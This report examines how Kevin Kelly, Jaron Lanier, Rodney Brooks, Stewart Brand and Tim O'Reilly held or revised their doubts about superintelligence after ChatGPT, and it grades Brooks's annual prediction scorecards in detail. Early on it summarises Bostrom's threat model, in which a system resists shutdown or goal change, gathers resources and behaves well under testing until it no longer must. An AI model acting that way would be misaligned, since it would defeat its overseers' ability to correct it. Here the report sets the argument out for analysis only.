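# How Wired-era skeptics of superintelligence revised or held their views after ChatGPT

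## Who are the five skeptics, and what did they have to answer after ChatGPT?

Kevin Kelly, Jaron Lanier, Rodney Brooks, Stewart Brand and Tim O'Reilly are writers, engineers and publishers who shaped the way the American computer industry talks about itself. Each wrote for *Wired*, the San Francisco magazine that began in 1993, or moved in the circle around it. Each also has a reputation for doubting a prediction that many in that circle believed, that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and might then push humanity aside or destroy it. On 30 November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answered questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and many people who had ignored the prediction began to take it seriously. The five had already stated their views publicly, in some cases decades earlier, and have continued to discuss the subject since.

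The five are skeptics only in a loose sense. They never formed a school, and they disagree about a good deal. Brand even expects AI to outpace human thought, but this doesn't alarm him.

### The five

Kevin Kelly edited Brand's Whole Earth publications in the 1980s before becoming *Wired*'s founding executive editor. His books, from *Out of Control* (1994) to *The Inevitable* (2016), treat technology as growing and evolving much as living things do, which he mostly welcomes. He still writes and lectures about technology, and is the magazine's "senior maverick".

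Jaron Lanier founded VPL Research, which sold some of the first virtual-reality goggles and gloves in the 1980s, and later became one of the industry's best-known critics from within. His website lists *Wired* essays from 2020 and 2024, the 2020 one titled "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology". He works at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, and says on the site that he needs to keep his thoughts separate from the company's when he writes about technology.

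Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His link to *Wired* is mostly through Kelly, who featured Brooks's insect-like robots prominently in *Out of Control*. Brooks later co-founded Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. He therefore knows a great deal about how machines fail outside the laboratory, but also has a commercial interest in which robots investors believe in.

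In 1968, Stewart Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for people who wanted to run their own lives. He co-founded the WELL, an early online community, and conducted an interview for *Wired*'s first issue. Since 1996 he has done much of his work through the Long Now Foundation, which he set up with others to encourage people to think in terms of thousands of years.

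Tim O'Reilly founded O'Reilly Media, whose manuals taught a large share of working programmers, and did much to popularize the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0". *Wired* profiled him in 2005 as a trend spotter. Language models now do part of the work of the people who buy his company's books and training. He also co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, which studies what AI companies should disclose about their products.

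### The argument they were resisting

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a system could meet the looser definition without meeting OpenAI's. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965.

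A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a passage, and training adjusts its internal connections until the fragments that actually follow get high probabilities. Developers then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to make it a usable assistant. ChatGPT runs on an LLM.

The fullest statement of the case for worry before ChatGPT was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In its strongest short form it goes like this:

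1. The human level is no ceiling. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and have to fit inside a skull, while computer hardware runs millions of times faster and can fill a building.
2. A machine that is good enough at AI research can work on its own successor, so progress may speed up sharply somewhere near the human level.
3. Intelligence and goals are separate matters. A very capable system could pursue almost any final goal, including one that its designers specified badly.
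4. Almost any final goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, to keep its goal unchanged, and to acquire knowledge and resources. People would be in the way.
5. Good behaviour during testing proves little, because a system that understood its position would behave well until it no longer had to.
6. If one system pulled far enough ahead, nobody could correct it afterwards.

Bostrom gave the second step a simple form. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it (he calls the difficulty "recalcitrance"):

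dI/dt = O / R

Suppose that the system itself supplies the effort, so that O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as I rises, because smarter systems find the remaining problems easier, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means that growth continues until some physical limit stops it. But the same formula has a dull solution too. If R rises in proportion to I, so that every gain makes the next one correspondingly harder, growth is merely linear and nothing explodes. Most of the quarrel over an intelligence explosion is a quarrel about R, and in 2014 nobody had measured it. (Nor is it obvious that "intelligence" is the sort of thing that can sit on one side of an equation, which is roughly where Kelly gets off.)

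The argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious, or superintelligence to arrive by a particular date. Showing that superintelligence is two centuries away would make the problem less urgent, but it wouldn't remove any of the six steps. The five skeptics attacked different parts of the argument. Kelly rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence, Brooks disputed that superintelligence would arrive quickly and suddenly, and Lanier objected to treating software as a person. O'Reilly objected to the emphasis, because he thought companies and markets already behaved like badly instructed machines.

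### What changed after November 2022

Before ChatGPT, a skeptic could point out that each AI program did only one job, such as playing chess or labelling photographs. After ChatGPT, skeptics had to refine that argument, because a single network trained on text could draft a letter, explain a theorem and write passable code. Rival companies also rushed to launch similar products, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

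None of this established Bostrom's conclusion. The ChatGPT of 2022 had no evident goals of its own and was not designing its successor. It reached the world as a consumer product used by millions of people, rather than through a sudden leap inside a closed laboratory. Brooks could even claim some support for his older argument, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that people would meet a series of less capable and merely irritating machines long before any belligerent superintelligence. But ChatGPT shifted the burden onto people who had said that machines could not do certain things, who now had to say which things and why.

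Three public statements then put the question to anyone with a reputation in technology.

The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It cites Bostrom's book, but lists propaganda and lost jobs alongside "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A reader could share the worries about propaganda and jobs without accepting the one about nonhuman minds. Reuters reported that critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypse ahead of more immediate concerns.

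The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 left no room for such mixing. In a single sentence, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories mattered more than the wording. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. OpenAI's Sam Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out, while Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had signed the letter, were missing from the statement. For the five this was awkward. It had been possible to treat the fear of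 superintelligence as a hobby of philosophers and science-fiction readers, and now the people building the systems had put their names to it. (A cynic will answer that builders have reasons to advertise the power of what they build. That may be so of Altman; it is a poor explanation of Hinton, who had just left Google.)

The third, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), goes further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's meaning. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the release on 22 October, but the institute's own index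 dates it a month earlier. The index lists 134,015 signatures.

None of the five appears among the signatories checked for the pause letter or the extinction statement, but both checks were partial. For the pause letter, the check used an early list reposted in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). It has 1,377 entries, some of them duplicates, which is less than 5 per cent of the 31,810 signatures the letter eventually gathered. (The "Robert Brooks" on it is a professor in Sydney.) The extinction statement gives a better check, because the organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. In October 2024 the Center for AI Safety's page showed several hundred names, though not the whole list at once. The Chris Anderson among them runs the TED conferences and is not the former editor of *Wired*. These checks don't show whether any of the five signed the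 superintelligence statement, which would require searching its own, much longer list.

People close to them did sign. Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, signed the extinction statement, so Lanier's absence at least wasn't company policy. Sharing Brooks's general approach evidently didn't determine whether someone signed. Pattie Maes of MIT and Luc Steels of Brussels, who had worked on robots and software agents in much the same spirit as Brooks, both appear on Career Settler's copy of the pause letter. Maes also signed the extinction statement, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin and Andy Clark, a philosopher known for arguing that thinking depends on the body.

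Signatures are limited evidence of what someone believes, though. Schneier signed the extinction statement and wrote days later that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read it as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as something worth serious effort, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because people may not sign for many reasons: they disagree, they dislike petitions, or nobody asked them.

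### How to tell a revision from a restatement

So the evidence has to be pairs of dated statements by each man on the same matter, one from before ChatGPT and one from after. Matching the subject is the hard part, because "AI skepticism" covers at least four kinds of claim.

Some claims are about concepts, such as the claim that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. A test score can't directly refute a claim like that, though the claim can become less useful as machines improve along many dimensions at once. Claims about what machines can do are easier to refute. If someone holds that a system without a body will never manage some task, a bodiless system that manages it proves him wrong. Claims about timing can be checked when the predicted date arrives. Claims about which dangers deserve attention are partly value judgements, since a person can think fraud or concentrated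 corporate power more pressing than extinction without believing that extinction is impossible. ChatGPT mattered a lot for claims about what machines can do, somewhat for claims about timing, and hardly at all for claims about concepts or about which dangers deserve attention.

When a machine does what a critic thought it couldn't, the easiest reply is that it doesn't *really* understand what it is doing. That may be true, but it is a claim about concepts, and the critic's original claim about capability was still wrong.

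When two statements do concern the same matter, this report gives one of four verdicts. Suppose a skeptic once claimed that no computer would write a competent legal brief before 2040. He has *abandoned* the claim if he later says he was wrong, *narrowed* it if he now says only that no computer will do so without a lawyer checking the result, *held* it if he repeats it unchanged, and *hardened* it if he now says that no computer ever will. The verdicts describe what he claims, whether or not he is right. Narrowing is the hardest to interpret, because it can be an honest correction or a way to avoid ever being proved wrong. One test is whether the smaller claim was already in the original or appeared only after the larger one had failed.

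Neither silence nor a change of subject is enough to show whether a skeptic held or revised a view. Judging by the headlines alone, Lanier didn't revise his between two *Guardian* interviews he lists, though they could suggest that he backed away from extinction within four months, while others were moving towards it. The first, from 27 November 2022, three days before ChatGPT, was headlined "'Extinction is on the table'", but the headline goes on to mention "tech's existential threat to humanity", which covers much more than AI. The second, from 23 March 2023, the day after the date on the pause letter, was headlined "The danger isn't that AI destroys us. It's that it drives us insane", which rejects one route to disaster without ruling out others. He also plainly never thought that technology was safe.

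## What do Rodney Brooks's annual scorecards test, and how has he graded himself?

Brooks is the easiest of the five to check, because he invited people to do it. On 1 January 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, Brooks (2018) published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He has kept that promise so far, and has therefore commented publicly on the same claims both before and after ChatGPT.

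Brooks seems to have started the scorecards partly out of annoyance. He complained that pundits of every kind were making wild predictions about AI and nobody held them responsible for being right or wrong. He wanted people to be able to hold him responsible for his. He also thought that most of the wild predictions were much too early, and that people routinely underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread once somebody has shown that it works.

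### How the dates and colours work

Brooks labels nearly every date. NET ("no earlier than") means the event won't happen before that year, BY means it will have happened by the end of that year, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it won't happen before 2050. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which makes a window. By a count of the 2018 tables, the 43 predictions have 53 dates: 36 NET, 10 BY, 6 NIML, and one unlabeled. Since NIML is equivalent to NET 2050, 42 of the 53 dates are for predictions that something won't happen before a given year.

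Brooks chose the dates with a rule of thumb. If nobody has shown a thing working even in a laboratory, it is a long, long way off. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If some version is already widely used and only needs steady improvement, it may come fairly soon, provided that people want it. To show that demand matters, he cites IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses that engineers defined in 1996. It faced no technical obstacles, yet at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of any category of traffic. Brooks admits that, using his own method, he would have predicted that everyone would be using it by about 2010.

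So the scorecards mostly test beliefs about how quickly technology will advance, and they offer little evidence on whether Brooks is right about what intelligence is.

Brooks (2023) explains his colour coding most fully in *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*. Green marks an accurate prediction, red one that was too pessimistic because the event came sooner than he had said, and blue one that was too optimistic. A paler blue marks NET ("no earlier than") dates that were technically right but look silly years later because the event still hasn't happened. At that point he had 14 greens, one red and his first blue, and had used the paler blue once, for a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars.

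### The AI and robotics table

*Deep learning*, which comes up in several rows, is the training of neural networks with many layers. It was already the dominant method in AI when Brooks wrote.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | Date | His grading up to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics murmur about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Met |
| The technical press reports those limits | BY 2018 | Met |
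| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Met |
| Venture capitalists see that adding deep learning to a product is not enough | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Met in 2023, by LLMs |
| Press and researchers outgrow the Turing test and Asimov's three laws | NET 2022 | Met |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
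| A robot finds its way around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | No demo by January 2026; both product dates open |
| A robot gives old people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Called correct early, in mid-2026 |
| A robot carries a parcel the last ten yards into a house | Lab demo NET 2025; deployed NET 2028 | No demo; second date called correct early |
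| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023; deployed 2025 | Half met, then too optimistic |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot has a real idea of its own existence, or understands humans as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

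The top of this table is about talk, and some of it was cheap. On the first day of 2018 a prediction for 2017 could hardly fail, and Brooks's own comment beside it was that the thing was already happening. The popular-press row is more generous still. In January 2021 he passed it because *The Economist* and some others had come round to thinking that deep learning had been oversold. "Oversold" is a good deal weaker than "over". (The prediction was about newspapers, of course, and it could come true even if the newspapers were wrong.)

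Brooks graded himself harshly on his forecast about venture capitalists. That same January, he decided that many of them had seen through the hype earlier than he had predicted, and he called it stupid to have let his frustration with them drive the forecast. In January 2025 he complained that hype distorts where their money goes, so he may have marked himself down too soon. In January 2022 he wondered whether confirmation bias was making him see a shift away from the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A year later he was satisfied that the shift was real, because the excited press coverage of ChatGPT hardly mentioned the test.

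The robot rows are a better test. They describe physical jobs, and it is usually obvious whether a machine can do them. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, found little to report. Two home robots, Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner from a company called Matic, find their way about well but can't deal with a single step. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, while jointed hands have improved very slowly. A few laboratories have shown machines doing one elder-care task each. Nobody has shown a robot getting a parcel from the street into a house, which Brooks thinks a nine-year-old could do on first seeing the building, at least if the parcel weren't too heavy. (He should have scored that missing demonstration a year earlier, and says that he forgot.)

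This may surprise readers who have seen robots dance and somersault. Brooks answers that those performances are staged on hard floors, with a routine rehearsed for that exact floor, and that the robot isn't sensing and responding to a place it has never seen.

This view rests on a distinction Brooks has made since 1991. A machine is *situated* if it responds directly to the world as it is now, and *embodied* if it has a body that exchanges forces with the world. A robot with a talking, expressive face can be situated but hardly embodied, because its body does no physical work. A robot that steadies itself by waving its limbs after being thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. To lift an old person out of a bath, a robot must be both. Brooks thinks current training methods try to remove inertia and forces from the problem, and so produce "just apps with legs and arms".

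Nearly all of this is Brooks's own testimony, and he sells a rival kind of robot. He has some support from people with the opposite interest, though. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* story of 25 December 2025 in which leaders of humanoid-robot companies said their own field was overhyped, and the chief technology officer of one, Agility Robotics, said they were still trying to make a humanoid do useful work. These statements are better evidence than another roboticist's scepticism, but they describe the field at the end of 2025, and it has a lot of money in it.

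Brooks has become more skeptical about household robots. In 2018 he said that parcel-carrying robots would not be in use before 2028. In January 2026 he doubted that anyone would deploy one this decade and thought there might not even be a demonstration.

### Do LLMs count as something "beyond deep learning"?

Brooks is proudest of his prediction about the "next big thing", which is also the hardest to grade. In 2018 he wrote that somebody was already working on it, whatever it was, that papers about it already existed, and that earlier contenders would fail.

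In his yearly comments, Brooks looked for a new approach to AI. In January 2021 he saw no real candidates. In January 2022 he saw two or three, but all of them came out of deep learning, so none was "completely new". In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he reported that many people were converging on *neuro-symbolic* AI, which joins neural networks to the older technique of manipulating explicit symbols. A new journal on the subject had just appeared. He thought the approach would bring some short-term progress but didn't expect it to stand the test of time. He suggested that ChatGPT itself might be an example, since it had more machinery than a plain network. In the same post, he allowed that large language models "may find a niche".

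A year later Brooks (2024) claimed that his prediction had come true. He said that the next big thing was LLMs, that this had been clear by March 2023, and that the key paper, "Attention Is All You Need", had come out in 2017. That paper introduced the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. He admitted to some luck with the years and more luck with the paper.

The part about the paper holds up, since the paper first appeared in June 2017, about six months before the prediction. The timing is less clear-cut than it looks, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before his window opened. Brooks replies that ChatGPT was in the public mind in December 2022 but only grew into the big thing during 2023. His reply is fair, because the prediction was about general agreement, which a product release doesn't establish.

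The phrase "beyond deep learning" is a problem for Brooks's claim of victory, because an LLM is a deep neural network. He wrote in January 2026 that LLMs sit on top of the same sort of networks as before, with many more layers. In January 2022 he had said that candidates from the deep-learning tradition weren't new enough, and LLMs fail by that standard. The 2022 comment, which does the most damage to his claim, was no longer in the table when he claimed victory. He had removed most of the old comments to save space and sent readers to the previous year's page for them, and there is no reason to think he was hiding anything.

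Brooks has a better defence than the one he gives. Under the original post, a commenter he addresses as Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, and said he had meant only that the hype bubble would burst and that in a few years applicants to the top graduate schools would mention a new "poster child" for the power of AI more often than deep learning. LLMs fit that version of the prediction very well. The reply appears to date from soon after the post, long before he had a successful prediction to defend, so he can fairly rely on it.

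That makes it a correct prediction about fashion in AI. Brooks says much the same himself. He writes that next big things always happen that way, and that he had found the common thread and how long they take. The prediction is weak evidence that he saw where the technology was going, and in January 2026 he conceded that he'd had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs. Together, the first five rows describe deep learning running into its limits and something else taking over, but a much larger deep network took over.

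### The agent that was supposed to remember

The conversational agent was Brooks's most hopeful entry about software and the closest to what LLMs do. It had to carry long-term context and avoid patterns that a user would soon recognise. He expected it to move quickly from laboratory to product because people already had the platforms, Google Home and Amazon Echo, in their kitchens.

In January 2023, Brooks saw no sign of it. Nobody seemed to have connected ChatGPT to speech, and it showed no understanding of its dealings with a particular person over time. In January 2024, he gave himself half credit. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it didn't fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no updatable memory beyond its token buffer, the recent text the model works from. He left that comment unchanged in January 2025. In January 2026, he conceded, "I was too optimistic." He thought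 an LLM would need something like memory for past episodes, and probably continuous updating of the model.

This is the only date in the table without a label, listed simply as "Deployed systems: 2025". If Brooks had treated it as another NET, he could have marked the prediction correct, but he chose the reading that made it wrong. A lenient judge might even have passed it, since by 2025 ChatGPT could save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. But by then Brooks wanted an agent that talks as though it understands the flow of human worlds, emotions and expectations, a much stricter standard than the one in his 2018 table. He also made the untestable remark that the agent might have arrived on time without LLMs, though with poorer language.

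The verdict is *abandoned*, though it is an odd sort of abandonment for a skeptic, because what he gave up was a hope.

### Waymo and the "hemming and hawing" category

The stricter reading helps him on driverless taxis. In one row of the cars table, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. In his January 2025 scorecard, published on the same page as his *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he wrote that Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, now had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

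That would be red under the old key, but Brooks instead introduced a new category, *hemming and hawing*, for things that appear to have happened early but are not what companies promised or what people expected. Waymo fits this category because a car that can't determine what to do contacts a remote worker, who might tell it to pull out around a parked truck.

He had come to this the hard way. In 2022 he took three rides in one evening with Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, and described the service as truly driverless. He took almost forty more in 2023. Then in November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive answered that the cars had remote help for only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and that many requests resolved themselves before a person had even looked. Brooks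 was embarrassed at having believed the company. (A Cruise car had meanwhile dragged an injured pedestrian twenty feet, California suspended the service, and General Motors closed it down in December 2024.)

His main defence is that driverless taxis were supposed to be worth billions because nobody would have to pay a driver, and a service that needs paid helpers in a control room hasn't achieved that. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supported his case. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent in a spike of requests for human confirmation. The requests backed up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo said that the cars had handled most of this successfully and that it would make them more decisive. The incident still shows that remote workers were part of how the service ran at scale.

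Did he move the goalposts? Not entirely, because part of the stricter standard was already on record. In January 2019, commenting on a neighbouring row, Brooks wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That was years before Waymo's San Francisco service, and it counts for a good deal. But he also says that the remote workers don't touch the steering, the brakes or the accelerator, and that they give the car advice. Whether advice amounts to "operating it remotely" is not obvious. And in 2018 his only comment on the row itself was that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis can do this today, which sounds like a passenger's standard, and on that standard Waymo had very nearly arrived. (Brooks, who rides in the cars often, says that they are still fussier than human drivers about where they stop.)

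So the claim about driverless taxis is *narrowed*. A scorekeeper with only the 2018 row to go on would probably have coloured it red.

The intervention rate might settle the argument, but it is not public. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and a year later "every few miles". He says the companies don't advertise the figure. If the rate were once in a thousand miles, his economic argument would be much weaker.

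His other example is flying cars, which he defined carefully enough in 2018 that he has nothing to explain now. He said a flying car must be able to drive anywhere an ordinary car can, and its owner must not need a pilot's licence. The electric helicopters that companies now call flying cars don't meet that definition because they have no wheels to drive on. If he had defined "driverless" as carefully, he wouldn't have needed the new category.

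For years Brooks has shown a slide of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that the industry executives he was answering had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and by his account, on his strict standard, none had happened, even late.

### What the scoring leaves out

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so someone who believed that nothing new would ever work could get a perfect score by making only such predictions. As of mid-2026, Brooks has conceded one clear failure in his comments, his prediction about venture capitalists. His Waymo prediction is the other possible failure.

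Some of his predictions did run a real risk of being wrong, though. In 2018 he said that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and people on Twitter attacked him as a pessimist. In January 2023, after a strong quarter, he calculated that growth of 50 per cent a year would bring the share to 30 per cent in 2026 and prove him wrong. Growth then slowed, and the share for the first three quarters of 2025 was under 8.5 per cent, so he will be right. He now describes the date as probably "wildly optimistic", but the scorecard still marks the prediction green.

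Brooks sometimes forgets that NET means "no earlier than." In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he wrote that his dates for home-robot products, NET 2030 and NET 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory. But the lack of a demonstration makes a NET date safer. He evidently thinks of these dates as roughly when he expected things to happen. By that standard, he was too optimistic in nearly all his robot predictions, as he says in his commentary, and that result is more informative than the predictions he marked green.

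The BY dates are less flattering to Brooks. Eight of the ten are settled, and he missed two, both about spaceflight. Of the remaining six, one was for a year that had already ended, another depends on the generous reading of *The Economist*, and a third is about the next big thing. The other three are clear successes, one about the technical press in 2018 and two about crewed spaceflight.

In the same 2026 post he graded seven dates before they came due, six of them NETs:

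- fifty US cities with driverless taxis (NET 2028)
- a city district closed to human drivers (NET 2027)
- electric cars at 30 per cent of US sales (NET 2027)
- robots that give old people physical help (NET 2028)
- robots that deliver parcels over the last ten yards (NET 2028)
- regular paid flights to orbit (NET 2027)
- suborbital tourist flights more often than weekly (BY 2026)

Brooks made these calls early because few dates remained and he wanted to drop the long tables from his yearly post. For the two robots, he reasoned that at least eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress, and that a machine that doesn't yet work in a laboratory will not be in people's homes within eighteen months. For the taxis, he noted that Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to quintuple that number in 2027. These reasons are reasonable, but he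 could have waited, and until the end of 2027 his grades are themselves forecasts. He made a bolder early call in January 2024, when he marked his NIML for the Hyperloop, a scheme to shoot passengers through evacuated tubes, as correct 26 years ahead of time because Hyperloop One had shut down and he knew of no operating company still working on it.

Two of the seven calls need a second look. For the fifty cities, Brooks relaxed his definition to count taxis with remote helpers, "since the world has changed out from under me". That was generous, though he was going to pass anyway. He did not relax the definition for the 2032 row, where doing so would have hurt his score. He also introduces the two spaceflight calls by saying that events guarantee his predictions were correct, then admits a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic about the suborbital one. He dated that prediction "BY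 2026", and it will not happen in 2026, so it should count as a miss.

In his 2018 post, Brooks predicted that the first restricted driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2022. His scorecards from 2023 onwards give the date as no earlier than 2021, although he says he has never changed the text of the first three columns. The discrepancy doesn't affect his grade, because he doesn't consider any service before 2022 driverless in any meaningful way.

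Nobody seems to have published a formal independent grading, and the press has mostly repeated Brooks's own verdicts. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented him as the man to put everything in perspective, and New Savanna's blog post *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quoted his account of the next big thing under the tag "ho hum, steady as she goes". Readers have been more critical. One objected in 2023 that small delivery robots were already running in Tallinn, Helsinki and Hamburg, which would have contradicted his prediction that driverless parcel delivery would arrive no earlier than 2023, except that the prediction specifies a major US city. Brooks answered that everyone he had talked to with access to the machines said that people largely drove them remotely.

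The sharpest complaints come from a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), which shares its title with the Brooks post it discusses. One commenter found the Waymo grade self-congratulatory and thought the bar so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could clear it. He had heard that Waymo's cars went more than a hundred miles between interventions, which is hearsay, as is much of the evidence Brooks had. Another said that a credible scorecard belongs on a third-party site such as Metaculus, where forecasters give probabilities and somebody else decides what happened. Brooks gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how sure he was of any prediction, or whether the ones he was surest of came true more often.

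In his defence, Brooks warned in 2018 that it is almost impossible to define a prediction precisely, and that people would claim his later-dated events had already happened. But he could use that warning to justify almost any grade he gave himself.

### What is still open

Brooks counts 19 remaining predictions, which matches his tables if the 2032 taxi row is treated as closed. Nine are about cars (including flying cars), seven about robotics and AI, and three about space. Five of the 19 are marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"), and the rest have dates from 2030 to 2048.

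None of the 19 open predictions concerns superintelligence, and neither did any of the original 43 or the five Brooks added in 2025. The closest are those about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old, which all require much less than human intelligence, and two of them are about robots. Below the 2018 table, Brooks did write that there would be no general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things humans can do, and that point solutions would be the rule "for a long, long time to come". He put the field at less than 1 per cent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical capability, then said he had made the figure up and apologised in case it was ten times too high. He gave no date for any of this, so he has never had to grade it. If a program that outdid people at every kind of desk work appeared next year, all 19 predictions would stay open unless it also had an ongoing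 existence like the mouse's.

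## Has Brooks changed his view of language models and superintelligence?

Brooks published the reasoning behind his dates in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), about four months before he published the dates. He blames bad forecasts on seven habits of thought. People overrate a new technology in the short run, treat a future one as magic, and mistake one good performance for general competence. Words like "learn", which cover many different abilities, mislead them. They extend exponential curves too far, imagine, as Hollywood does, a world in which only one thing has changed, and assume that machines spread as quickly as software updates.

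Brooks was answering four predictions: that AGI is near, that self-improving AI will then take off by itself, that very capable machines will pursue values unlike ours, and that machines will come to dislike people and destroy them. He called the fourth "even wronger" than the third.

Brooks would like AGI to exist. He wrote in 2017 that it had always been his reason for working on robots and that it was possible in principle, though people might not be smart enough to build it. By AGI he means an autonomous agent that operates in the world much as a living being does, so a program that outdid everyone at desk work would not qualify. He was more dismissive of superintelligence. When a commenter objected that his style of argument could also dismiss global warming, Brooks replied that data had long supported warming, but there was "no evidence at all that super intelligence machines are possible".

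The two positions are compatible. Humans show that human-level intelligence can exist (Brooks told another commenter that he liked to think he was a thinking machine himself), and nobody has yet encountered anything far above it. But asking for data is an uncomfortable policy if superintelligence might have to appear only once to do serious harm.

### Performance and competence

Brooks's best-known argument, which he had already made in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), is about an inference people make without noticing:

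1. A person does one task well, such as saying that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park.
2. Onlookers conclude that the person knows many related things: what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far it flies, whether a three-month-old can play.
3. They are nearly always right, because in adults these abilities come together.
4. A machine labels the same photo correctly.
5. Onlookers draw the same conclusion about the machine, and this time they are wrong, because its ability to label photos came without the rest.

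One reader pointed out that toddlers are also an exception to the pattern, since a child can call something purple and still be baffled by the question "what color is this?" Brooks answered that he had meant adults.

In 2017, Brooks wrote that image labellers had no chance of answering his six questions about Frisbee, because they could only label more images. A language model can now answer at least five of them without seeing the photo; the sixth asks about today's weather. Brooks still warns against inferring competence from performance, but he has softened his description of the machines. In 2017 he called AI systems "incredibly narrow in what they can do", while in March 2023 he wrote that a program's competence "may be extraordinarily narrow".

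Brooks is right to warn that a good performance doesn't prove competence, but he sometimes infers too much from this. Showing that a model lacks competence requires evidence of that model's own failures, since one model's mistakes are poor evidence about its successor.

### Exponentials and grumpy machines

Brooks's favourite example of exponential growth that stopped is the iPod's storage. About $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes in 2003, and that capacity doubled each year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Brooks, who was raising money for his MIT laboratory at the time, used to extend the series for sponsors and ask what people would do with all that memory. Ten more years of doubling would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256. The doubling stopped because 160 gigabytes was enough to hold any reasonable person's music, not because it had reached a physical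 limit.

According to Brooks, an exponential can fail because it reaches a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because it was never exponential. He put AI in the last group. He called deep learning an isolated event because it had taken thirty years to develop and nobody had predicted it. He thought there might be other such events, but that no law determined how often they would occur.

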